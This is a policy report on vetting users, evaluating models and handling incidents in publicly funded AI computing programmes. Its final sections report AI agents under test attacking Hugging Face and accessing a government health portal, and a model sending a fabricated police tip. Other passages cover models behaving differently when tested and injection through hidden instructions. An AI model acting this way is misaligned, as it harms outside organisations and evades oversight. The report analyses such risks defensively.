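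Oak Ridge's secure track, an enclave called Citadel, does not need a separate supercomputer. Regulated projects use the same large machines as everyone else but have separate login nodes, data-transfer nodes and file systems, according to a talk Fuson gave to Oak Ridge's users. Users can connect only from approved network addresses, and the enclave offers no long-term storage. The laboratory also checks team members' nationality and bars citizens of some countries from the project. The hospital researcher would have to register her hospital's network addresses in advance and could not work from a café.

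These protections apply to regulated data, mainly health records and information covered by arms export rules. A virology model trained on published genomes may use neither, so it could end up on the ordinary system even if its weights were dangerous. An agency could fix this fairly cheaply by admitting projects to the enclave based on what the model may be able to do as well as what data it uses.

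### Vetting for the Genesis Mission

The Genesis order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs the Secretary of Energy to establish procedures that ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization of users and collaborators", but sets no deadline for them. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), a commentary published within weeks of the order, noted that the order left open who could use the platform and how DOE would vet them.

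In a March 2026 presentation, DOE (2026) reported that a department-wide group of experts was devising a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. The department's public description of the platform does not show what the group decided. The first funding round already gives 342 organisations, including universities and private companies, access to the American Science Cloud, according to GovCIO Media. DOE's *Genesis Mission Public-Private Partnerships Team* outlines the process a DOE partnerships team uses to bring in new partners. Until a common plan appears, each laboratory presumably applies its own user rules along with DOE's general orders.

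The phrase "highest standards" is a poor guide for writing the plan because, taken literally, it would put a student running a public climate model through the same checks as someone handling weapons data. The order would be easier to carry out if DOE read the phrase as requiring the highest standard appropriate to each project.

Vetting users also doesn't control what they do with a model outside the programme's facilities. Sokhansanj and Arnold ask what happens when a private scientist combines a federal model with laboratory work done elsewhere. Even if the programme had vetted that scientist thoroughly, it would have no say over the experiments unless the model's release terms provided for it.

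### Rules on foreign users

Suppose the hospital researcher's postdoc is a Chinese citizen. At least three sets of rules could affect him.

NSF's research security rules, updated in July 2025, apply mostly to people named on funding proposals. Senior researchers must take research security training and certify that they are not in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, a scheme through which China, Russia, Iran or North Korea rewards researchers for things such as passing on work without permission. Universities must keep the documents that support researchers' disclosures and report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from those countries. A request for machine time is not a funding proposal, so these rules probably don't cover a postdoc who only has an account.

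ACCESS, the programme that allocates NSF-funded computing, including some NAIRR machines, applies a broader rule to users. Since October 2025, they must not be "associated with" state sponsors of terrorism or with organisations on several federal lists, a rule ACCESS attributes to updated NSF policy (ACCESS 2025). One of these lists is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes some large Chinese universities. Someone who works at a listed university is clearly associated with it, but it is less clear whether someone who earned a degree there ten years ago is. NSF should define "associated with", because cautious administrators may otherwise reject anyone with a listed university on their CV.

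DOE's rules depend on citizenship and on the subject of the work. Order 142.3C, which DOE (2026) issued on 31 March, requires an assessment of the counterintelligence risk that certain visitors and assignees pose. It also requires officials to apply any statutory ban first, including an absolute ban on citizens or agents of certain countries at specified facilities. DOE exempts dual citizens who hold US citizenship. The 2025 revision of DOE's list of sensitive technologies, the *S&T Risk Matrix* (2026), gave priority to AI, so AI projects are likely to receive closer attention.

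Access rules also apply to remote users. Berkeley Lab (2026) applies DOE's foreign access programme to users as well as staff. It reports that since late 2025 DOE has had to give certain approvals before access begins, whereas previously it could give them afterwards. In *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign Nationals*, Young (2025) told colleagues that vetting for some nationalities would take 45 days, up from seven. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Appropriate use policy* generally allows foreign nationals to use its machines, even from abroad. The table shows how far the rules differ.

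| Source of the rule | People it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OLCF | Citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | No account, and nobody may run work on their behalf |
| NLR | Citizens of those five countries, and people or companies located there or in Crimea | No access |
| ACCESS | Anyone associated with state sponsors of terrorism or listed organisations | No account |
| Young, on DOE's vetting at Jefferson Lab | Nationals of Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Syria, Belarus, Russia and China who are not US citizens | 45 days of vetting |

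The postdoc could therefore get an ordinary Oak Ridge account after a delay, but the laboratory's nationality check for regulated data might exclude him from the hospital project.

Export law adds another restriction. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Even a conversation within the United States can therefore require a licence. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule, and it does not cover published information or most basic research intended for publication.

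Running a job on an advanced chip does not usually reveal how the chip works, so most users never encounter this rule, though administrators are more likely to. Berkeley Lab's *Confidential, sensitive and proprietary info* warns that the systems at NERSC, its supercomputing centre, include proprietary technology from the manufacturer Cray that foreign nationals cannot access without a licence. A separate rule, issued in January 2025, would have controlled exports of the most capable closed models' weights, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

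The political pressure is for tighter limits. In June 2026, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Energy to object to Chinese nationals' access to the laboratories, citing about 1,900 short visits in the 2025 fiscal year. That figure does not include computer accounts or show how many visits caused harm. The concern about espionage is reasonable, but a test based on nationality alone delays thousands of honest researchers and misses an American paid by a foreign intelligence service.

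### Customers of commercial clouds

Someone who rents accelerators from a private company may face fewer checks than a NAIRR applicant. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The rules the department proposed in January 2024 would have required providers to collect details such as a customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same.

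The proposal also included a duty to report when foreign customers trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. That duty came from a separate October 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in place, but Commerce had not issued a final identity rule by the end of 2025. An agency drafting a contract should check for later action and not assume that its provider is required by federal law to identify its customers. Sanctions and export law still apply, so a provider may not knowingly serve a barred customer.

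Vetting users matters most for private data centres on federal land, where a tenant could rent machines to thousands of customers whom no public programme has reviewed. DOE could require identity checks in the lease. The checks would need to establish who owns each corporate customer, because a foreign buyer can set up an American company and rent through it.

### What job records reveal

A cluster's scheduler records who ran each job, on how many nodes, and for how long. Many clusters also record how busy the accelerators were and how much data moved between nodes. The earlier formula for training compute gives an upper limit on a job's computation from its node count and duration, assuming every accelerator ran at full speed.

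A 21-day job on 512 accelerators, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, can perform at most about 9 × 10²³ operations. That is less than 1% of a 10²⁶ threshold, and the operator can calculate this without opening any files.

Communication patterns help identify the type of work. In a typical large training run, data exchange at every step produces regular bursts of heavy traffic across the whole job. In a weather simulation, each node mostly exchanges data with the few that handle neighbouring regions. A finished model answering questions produces irregular traffic that rises and falls with demand. These signs are not conclusive, because some physics programs also exchange data across all nodes at regular intervals, and a user who wants to hide a training run can split it into smaller jobs.

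The records can't show what a model is for. The two fine-tuning projects described earlier, one on virology data and the other on court opinions, could each use eight accelerators for the same time and leave almost identical job records. Even reading the files might not reveal a model's purpose, because a chemist could use a model that predicts whether a molecule is poisonous either to avoid making a poison or to make one.

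Automatic alarms would also flag many legitimate jobs. Suppose a cluster runs 100,000 jobs a year and ten break the rules. A detector that catches 90% of the bad jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would flag nine bad jobs and roughly 1,000 good ones. Staff should therefore respond to an alarm by asking the user about the job rather than searching their files. Alarms are most useful for comparing a job with the approved proposal. If a project that asked for eight accelerators starts using 512, staff can usually clear up the matter with a polite email.

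Researchers have good reasons to want confidentiality. Job records can reveal that a group has started a large new project months before it publishes, and users' files can contain patient records or a partner company's secrets. OLCF's right to read everything without notice makes investigations easy, but it may drive away hospitals and companies with legal duties to protect their data.

A fairer policy would collect the size, duration and traffic volume of every job, but let staff open files only for a stated reason, with a second person's approval and a permanent record of the access. It would also delete detailed job records after a fixed period. Waiting for approval would delay an investigator by a few hours, so the policy would need an exception for an attack in progress. These limits would give users some assurance that staff could not browse their work out of curiosity.

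### Administrators and other insiders

The people with the most access to the machines never apply for an allocation. OLCF tells its users that employees and authorised vendor staff with root privileges can access all data on its systems and log in as other users. A programme that spends 45 days vetting a foreign postdoc should vet a vendor's technician with root privileges more thoroughly, because the technician has more access.

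NIST's baselines require organisations to screen people before giving them access to a system, but each organisation largely decides what the screening involves. Staff at national laboratories generally undergo a federal background investigation to get their identity cards. At a university cluster not subject to FISMA, staff may undergo only the usual hiring check, and student administrators may not be checked at all.

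Background checks can reveal a criminal record or serious debts, but they can't predict that someone will become angry with their employer next year. Closely monitoring employees' private lives would be expensive and unpleasant, and it might drive good engineers away. Limiting what each administrator can do is usually more worthwhile. Administrators can receive root privileges for one task and lose them a few hours later. Different people can control the machines, the encryption keys and the logs.

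When an administrator logs in as another user and the log records only that user's name, a theft by the administrator will look like a theft by the user. The cluster should record both names and store the record where administrators cannot change it. When an administrator leaves, the operator must also change any shared passwords and keys that person knew, because closing a personal account leaves those working.

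### Accounts for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a series of steps, such as submitting a training job, reading the results and trying again with new settings. One goal of the Genesis platform is to support complex agent workflows, according to DOE's March 2026 presentation.

Account rules written for people do not fit AI agents well. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reserves each account for the individual named in the application and requires a one-time code at login. An agent would probably run inside a session that the researcher has already opened. It would have all the researcher's access rights, and no one could tell from the logs whether the researcher or the agent had deleted a file.

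An agent should have no authority of its own. It acts for the person who started it, who remains accountable, but it does not need everything that person may do. The rule can be written as

rights(agent) = rights(user) ∩ needs(task)

where ∩ means that the agent gets only what appears in both sets. The hospital researcher might have 20,000 node-hours and access to all her project's files. An agent that searches for a better training setting might need 200 node-hours, one dataset and one folder for results, with no internet connection. If it went wrong, it could waste at most 1% of her allocation. If it started a second agent, that agent's rights would have to fit within its own.

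These limits matter because someone could hide instructions in a web page or a dataset's description, and an agent that reads them may treat them as part of its task. An agent with no outside connection can't send patient records away, even if it tries to follow such instructions.

Revoking an agent's access takes more than cancelling its password. Work that the agent has already submitted to the scheduler can start hours after its login has expired. An operator would need to:

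1. Suspend the agent's identity and cancel its credentials.
2. Cancel its queued and running jobs.
3. Do the same for any agents it started.
4. Preserve its logs and files for investigators.

This is practical only if each agent has its own identity, linked to a named person. The cluster can then stop one agent without locking out the researcher, and can stop all her agents automatically when her account closes. Separate identities take work to set up, so many researchers will be tempted to run agents under their own logins. An operator could discourage this by making an agent account as quick to get as a test allocation.

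### Smaller institutions and foreign collaborators

Each check takes time, and small institutions have less to spare. A large research university has export control officers and lawyers who have signed many user agreements. A small college may have one grants officer who has never seen such an agreement. For its students, a 45-day check would take up half of a three-month test project. As a result, a programme meant to widen access would mostly serve institutions that already had it. Foreign collaborators face the longest delays, and some will choose another project or country, in which case the United States would lose their work.

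This is a strong objection to vetting everyone the same way, but a weaker one to vetting itself. Programmes can match the checks to the project, and existing ones already do to some extent. ACCESS examines larger requests more closely, and Oak Ridge has separate tiers for open, moderate and regulated work. Checks based only on size would miss a small virology project, so the tier should also depend on the data and what the model may be able to do.

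A class using public data and a published model would need little more than proof of enrolment and a cap on computing. An ordinary research project would need verified identities and a short review. Only projects with sensitive data, restricted weights or dangerous capabilities would require individual background checks, and those projects would run in an enclave.

Tiers give users a reason to describe a project as more harmless than it is. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping restricted models and data out of the open tier and by comparing jobs with what users said they would run. A user could still bring in a public model and dangerous data, and the checks might miss them. This is hard to prevent on any open machine, and the user could instead rent eight accelerators from a cloud company.

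Tiering will not help a small college that has a legitimate project in the highest tier. NAIRR's operations centre could verify people once and share the result with every resource provider. It could also supply a standard user agreement and someone to answer questions about export rules. Laboratories would probably insist on making the final decision on access, and DOE must follow its own orders on foreign nationals, but even partial sharing would save the college's grants officer several weeks.

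## Testing models and deciding on their release

Someone has to test a finished model to find out what it can do, because identity checks and job records don't show this. NAIRR's operations centre could verify everyone on the virology project from the earlier sections and still not know whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. Someone also has to decide what happens if the test result is bad.

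A public programme can set the terms for testing and releasing models through an evaluation clause in the agreement that grants a project its computing time. Executive Order 14141 and its evaluation terms are no longer in force, so an agency would have to write its own clause.

### Writing an evaluation clause

| Question | Wording that leaves a gap | Wording an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
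| Which models? | Advanced models | Any model that meets the programme's compute, capability or data trigger, including a fine-tuned copy of someone else's model |
| When? | As appropriate | Before training, at set checkpoints, and before anyone outside the project receives the weights |
| Who tests? | The project | A named tester that the project neither chooses nor pays |
| With what access? | Reasonable access | The checkpoint itself, a version without safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it |
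| For which hazards? | Safety risks | Named tests for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and leaks of training data |
| What follows? | The project reports the results | A stated result moves the weights to a more secure machine and blocks release until a named official decides |

A clause that omits the last row requires a team to submit a report but doesn't restrict its decision to release the model. A team could find that its model gives real help with a pathogen, report this accurately to the agency, and publish the weights the same day without breaking the agreement.

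The clause can't require full testing of every model. CAISI, the government's testing centre, had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, while the NAIRR pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators. Even one model per team would overwhelm the centre. Most projects should need only a short declaration, and only the few that meet a trigger should need full testing. A team that trains 20 versions of a model could have the testers examine the most capable one and any it plans to release. The clause should also specify which changes call for a new test. Further training clearly does, and adding a tool may too, because a model can often do more when it can run code or search the web.

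Testing during a run leaves a gap that is easy to calculate. In the worst case, a dangerous ability appears just after one checkpoint test and goes unnoticed until the next one is finished:

longest delay = time between tests + time one test takes

If a 30-day run is tested every ten days and each test takes five days, the delay could reach 15 days, or half the length of the run. A one-day automated test every five days would cut the delay to six days. It therefore makes sense to run quick tests at checkpoints and save slower ones for the end. When a project fine-tunes a public model, testers can also test the original before training starts and later measure how much the project has added.

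The team that built a model knows it best but also wants to publish it. A commercial tester that the team hires may worry about losing the next contract. CAISI has neither conflict of interest, but it is small. The team could run the automated tests, and an outside tester could repeat some of them with questions the team has never seen.

Testers need a version without safeguards because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. If the programme plans to publish the weights, outsiders will be able to retrain the model, so the most relevant test is of a version the testers have retrained for the harmful task. If it plans to offer the model only through a website, the safeguards also need their own test. In either case, the testers' copy could be stolen, so their machines need the same protection as the cluster that trained the model. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements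 With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began work in March with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential.

The list of hazards has to fit the project. The hospital researcher would learn almost nothing about her model from tests for cyberattacks and weapons, because its main danger is that it might reproduce patients' records. In August, NIST published a draft framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for building evaluations suited to particular uses, and took comments on it until 6 October.

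The clause also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the testers miss it. If they haven't finished after 30 days, a programme could let ordinary projects go ahead but keep the hold on projects that started at a high provisional level. Teams would have a reason to cooperate if a good result could lower their level of protection.

### What CAISI does now

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated theirs. Meta was not among the five, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier lab was taking part.

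The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Some of the 40 or so evaluations covered leading unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters because a good test question about a weapon may be secret. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

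CAISI also tests models whose weights are already public. Hansen reported for MeriTalk that CAISI was looking in February for companies to host such models. It wanted hosts that could set up a new model quickly and would not keep the data from its tests.

Measured against the table above, this practice gives testers strong access to models but attaches weak consequences to the results. Developers take part voluntarily, and NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release. The agreements are with companies, so a university team that trains a model on public machines has no agreement with CAISI unless its programme arranges one.

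The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. It called for a classified set of tests and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to CIO Dive, an earlier version allowed up to 90 days, but technology executives and some of the President's advisers thought that was too long.

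The order does not say what should happen if a model does badly. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. An evaluation clause in a computing agreement differs from such requirements because a team that dislikes the terms can train its model elsewhere. The agency would still need legal authority from outside the order to impose the clause.

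### Changes at CAISI since the renaming

CAISI's position has become less certain since September. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that White House officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of their offices.

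The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that CAISI has no permanent director and that the head of NIST is filling in. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others think a centre closer to the President might get more attention and money. Both groups could be right. A public programme that relies on CAISI can partly protect itself by requiring the testers to send their full report to the project and the agency at the same time, so neither depends on a version someone else has edited.

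CAISI has continued to work on testing methods. On 24 November it asked for comments by 22 February on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. CAISI's draft advice on testing is therefore public, although its recent results are not.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that safety tests should be public, standardised and easy to interpret. Taylor, who set up the centre and now runs an AI company, wrote after disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked outside organisations during tests. He thinks the ability to check such systems is falling behind their capabilities. But if all the test questions are public, developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without changing what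 it can do. A sensible compromise is to publish the method, a few sample questions and the results, and keep the remaining questions secret.

### What a clean test result can show

Testers ask a model for dangerous help 300 times, and it refuses every time. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance p of a failure, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

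p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. For other numbers of clean runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives a close estimate of this upper limit.

A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests might be acceptable if only ten researchers use it. If the public made a million such requests, the model would give 10,000 harmful answers. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. Computers can generate that many answers, but a person or program also has to judge each one correctly.

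The runs are often less independent than they look. If the testers asked 30 questions ten times each and the model always answered a given question the same way, they have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

Attackers also keep trying until something works. If one attempt in 50 gets past the safeguards, testers who stop after ten attempts have an 82% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

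A more basic problem is that a model might recognise a test, perhaps from invented company names or unusually tidy files, and behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. The 300 runs would then measure only the failure rate in tests, and running three million would only measure that rate more precisely. Testers can make their tests more like real work and compare the results with a sample of actual use, but no formula can derive the failure rate in ordinary use from the rate in tests.

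A single success on a test of ability proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts or lacked the right tools. Testers should therefore report how hard they tried, including how many hours they spent and whether they fine-tuned the model.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, are also limited because they cover only a sample of the possible questions. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISI. Its 600 questions concern dual-use chemistry, which could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and found that they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

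If the 600 questions are a random sample of all such questions, the margin of error for the best models is

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.038

or nearly four percentage points either way. If an evaluation clause set a limit of 65%, a model that scored 67% might really be below it. The clause should say how to treat results this close, for instance by requiring a second set of questions.

Accuracy is also only part of what matters. In a comment on a NIST draft about automated benchmarks, Princeton University researchers described a study of 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Their preliminary results fit with reports from the field that AI agents do less well in real use than on benchmarks. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

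### The laboratory trial

The best way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' filters for dangerous questions switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each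 participant was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though this difference could also be due to chance. More people in the AI group than in the internet group reached each intermediate step, with few exceptions. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

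The models' help may have been limited because they often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice can't easily spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

This is reassuring evidence, but it is weak evidence of safety. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. With so few finishers, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

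n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The first bracket gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people per group, or 500 in all. That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited for what was already the largest trial of its kind.

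The results also aged quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model before the eight weeks were over, and the researchers gave the AI group access to both. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. By the end of 2026 the models in the trial were several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested novices, so the trial doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist, and it did not cover obtaining the materials or setting up a laboratory.

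The laboratory work alone took nearly twice as long as the 30 days of access in the June order, so an evaluation clause can't require a trial before every release. Trials would be more useful for checking the quick tests. An agency could fund one every year or two, run the usual benchmarks on the same models, and see which scores correlate with real help in the laboratory. If scores on a benchmark rise sharply while people's success rates hardly change, that benchmark is a poor basis for blocking a release. But waiting for a trial to confirm a danger before acting would also be unwise, because thousands of people might have downloaded the model by then.

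### Open release, staged access and withholding

NAIRR's rule on open results clearly covers papers but may not cover model weights, so an agreement should set separate terms for the paper, the code, the data and the weights. The virology team could publish its findings and most of its code while withholding the weights.

The argument for publishing weights is strong for most models. Taxpayers paid for the work, other scientists can check and build on it, and a small college can run the model without asking permission. A hospital can run it on its own machines and keep its records private. Outside researchers can look for flaws that the developers missed.

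The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can fix it for all users that day. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using the flawed version. If the hospital researcher's model turns out after release to reproduce patients' records, she can publish a better version, but the records stay public.

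Whether to release a model depends largely on what it would add to what people can already get. If testers find that the virology model is no more helpful to a would-be attacker than the public model it came from, there is little reason to withhold it. But small increases can add up over many releases. If each new model is allowed to be up to 10% more helpful to an attacker than the best public one, ten releases in a row could make the best public model about 2.6 times as helpful (1.1¹⁰). The agency should therefore also compare every model with a fixed limit.

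Staged access is a middle course. The programme first offers the model through a website or other interface that it can monitor, then gives the weights to vetted researchers, and publishes them later if nothing goes wrong. The June order uses a form of this for cyber capabilities, under which the government and developers are to choose trusted partners who get covered models early. Early access lets defenders find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have the same tool. It helps less in biology because developing a vaccine or drug takes far longer than writing a software patch.

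Staged access costs money for as long as it lasts. A 140-gigabyte model such as the hospital researcher's needs at least two H100 accelerators, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the Institute for Progress figure of $11,250 per chip per year, the two cost $22,500 a year before electricity, staff and monitoring. A research group can seldom pay this once its grant has ended, so the model may become unavailable even though nobody found anything wrong with it. The programme should either host staged models itself or set a date on which the weights become public unless an official extends the restriction. Staged access also protects imperfectly, because users can bypass the safeguards or copy the model by distillation.

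Withholding a model altogether should be rare. It makes sense when tests show that the model gives serious help with mass-casualty weapons, or when it reproduces confidential records and the team can't fix the problem. Withholding means lost research and a worse return on public money. The team must also guard the dangerous model for years or delete it, and deletion is often better if nobody has a good use for the weights.

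### Who should decide

Researchers understand their own models and bear the consequences of a delay, so they are well placed to decide on release in the great majority of cases, where a model meets no trigger. When a model does meet one, they have a conflict of interest, because publication helps them get jobs and grants while the possible harm falls on other people. A university shares some of that interest and may have nobody qualified to assess a virology model.

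The testers shouldn't decide whether to release a model either. They can measure how much it helps someone make a pathogen, but weighing that against its value to medicine is a different kind of judgement. If they did both, they might also be tempted to adjust the measurement to fit the outcome they preferred.

The remaining option is for the agency that supplied the computing to decide, since it is accountable to Congress and can consider the public benefit. It would tend to be too cautious, because officials get blamed for a release that goes wrong but hardly ever for withholding a useful model. Political pressure could also push them to release a model or withhold it. A small panel could advise the official making the decision, with specialists in the hazard, a scientist who would use the model, and someone from outside the agency. The official would have 30 days to decide and would give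 written reasons, and the team could appeal to someone more senior. The agency would publish a summary that left out any dangerous detail.

The team should know the release rules before it begins training. A doctoral student who learns after two years that she can't release her model may have lost part of her thesis. If the agreement states the tests and thresholds at the start, she can choose another dataset or plan a thesis that doesn't depend on publishing the weights.

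Companies need different terms, because a company that trains a commercial model on the Genesis platform will probably want to keep the weights secret, and an obligation to publish them would drive it away. The Department of Energy could instead require testing and ask for something else in return for public computing, such as free access for researchers. At a private data centre on federal land, the public hasn't paid for the models. The department could still require testing in the lease, but it would have a much weaker claim to decide whether a harmless model should be open.

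## Preparing for and reporting incidents

Testing a model can cause harm before anyone has decided whether to release it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

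A second case took longer to emerge. On 18 June, OpenAI agents gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Other developers have had similar incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half affected outside organisations, none of which was training or testing an agent at the time. The writer's own count is more than 80, though a security company has an interest in the higher number.

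### Two kinds of incident

In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these breach the limits its operator set on the task or weaken human oversight. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, introduced this definition in October 2026, according to the National Law Review. The agent is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a computer system or the information on it.

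Suppose the hospital researcher lets an agent tune her model and gives it access to one dataset and one results folder. If a thief uses her password to open another project's files, the university has a cybersecurity incident. If the agent finds a way to open those files to get more training data, the university has a control incident, although no attacker was involved. One event can be both. The July attack was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

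SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2024 CISA exercise that defined an AI incident by the danger to the AI system, the systems connected to it and their information. Staff who use only this older definition would check whether someone had harmed their cluster, and could miss an agent that was using a cluster that was working normally to harm someone else. Some control incidents don't involve a break-in. TechRadar's piece recounts that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that it went unnoticed for 72 days.

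The agencies' definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, so it excludes cases where an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. The exclusion is logical because those cases need a different remedy, but an operator may need weeks to find out whether hidden instructions were involved. A funding agreement should therefore require a report whenever an agent breaches its limits, and let investigators classify the cause afterwards.

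Control incidents can also be small. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for failures of oversight with potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent reading the wrong folder is far less serious, but the incident may reveal a weakness that a more capable agent could exploit.

NIST last revised SP 800-61, its general guidance on incidents, in April 2025. It plans to update the guidance again and may add a similar distinction. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

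### The ten practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, the agencies' joint document, sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page lists it under 16 October. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so hardly any of them are needed for a student's small language model. The table restates each stage as a duty that a funding agreement could include.

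| Stage | Duty on the operator | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1 and 2) | Assess the risks before agents start, give them only the access their task needs, and rehearse a shutdown every year | Signed risk assessment, list of permissions, results of the rehearsal |
| Detect (3 and 4) | Write down each agent's limits, monitor it from systems it can't reach, and test the monitors | The written limits, alert logs, a record of what the monitors missed in tests |
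| Respond (5 and 6) | Stop the agents involved, cancel any credentials they reached, and preserve evidence | Times of the alert and the shutdown, logs, checkpoints |
| Recover (7) | Keep the agents stopped until a named official approves a restart | Results of the restart checks, signed statement of the remaining risk |
| Report (8 to 10) | Notify affected parties, the funding agency and any authority that the law specifies, by fixed deadlines | Copies of the notices and the times staff sent them |

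The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Where possible, operators should build new machines for each run and discard them afterwards. They should let agents connect only to approved addresses and pay special attention to any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. The Vanguard USA reports that runs should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. One assessment can cover several runs, which helps researchers who may launch hundreds of short ones.

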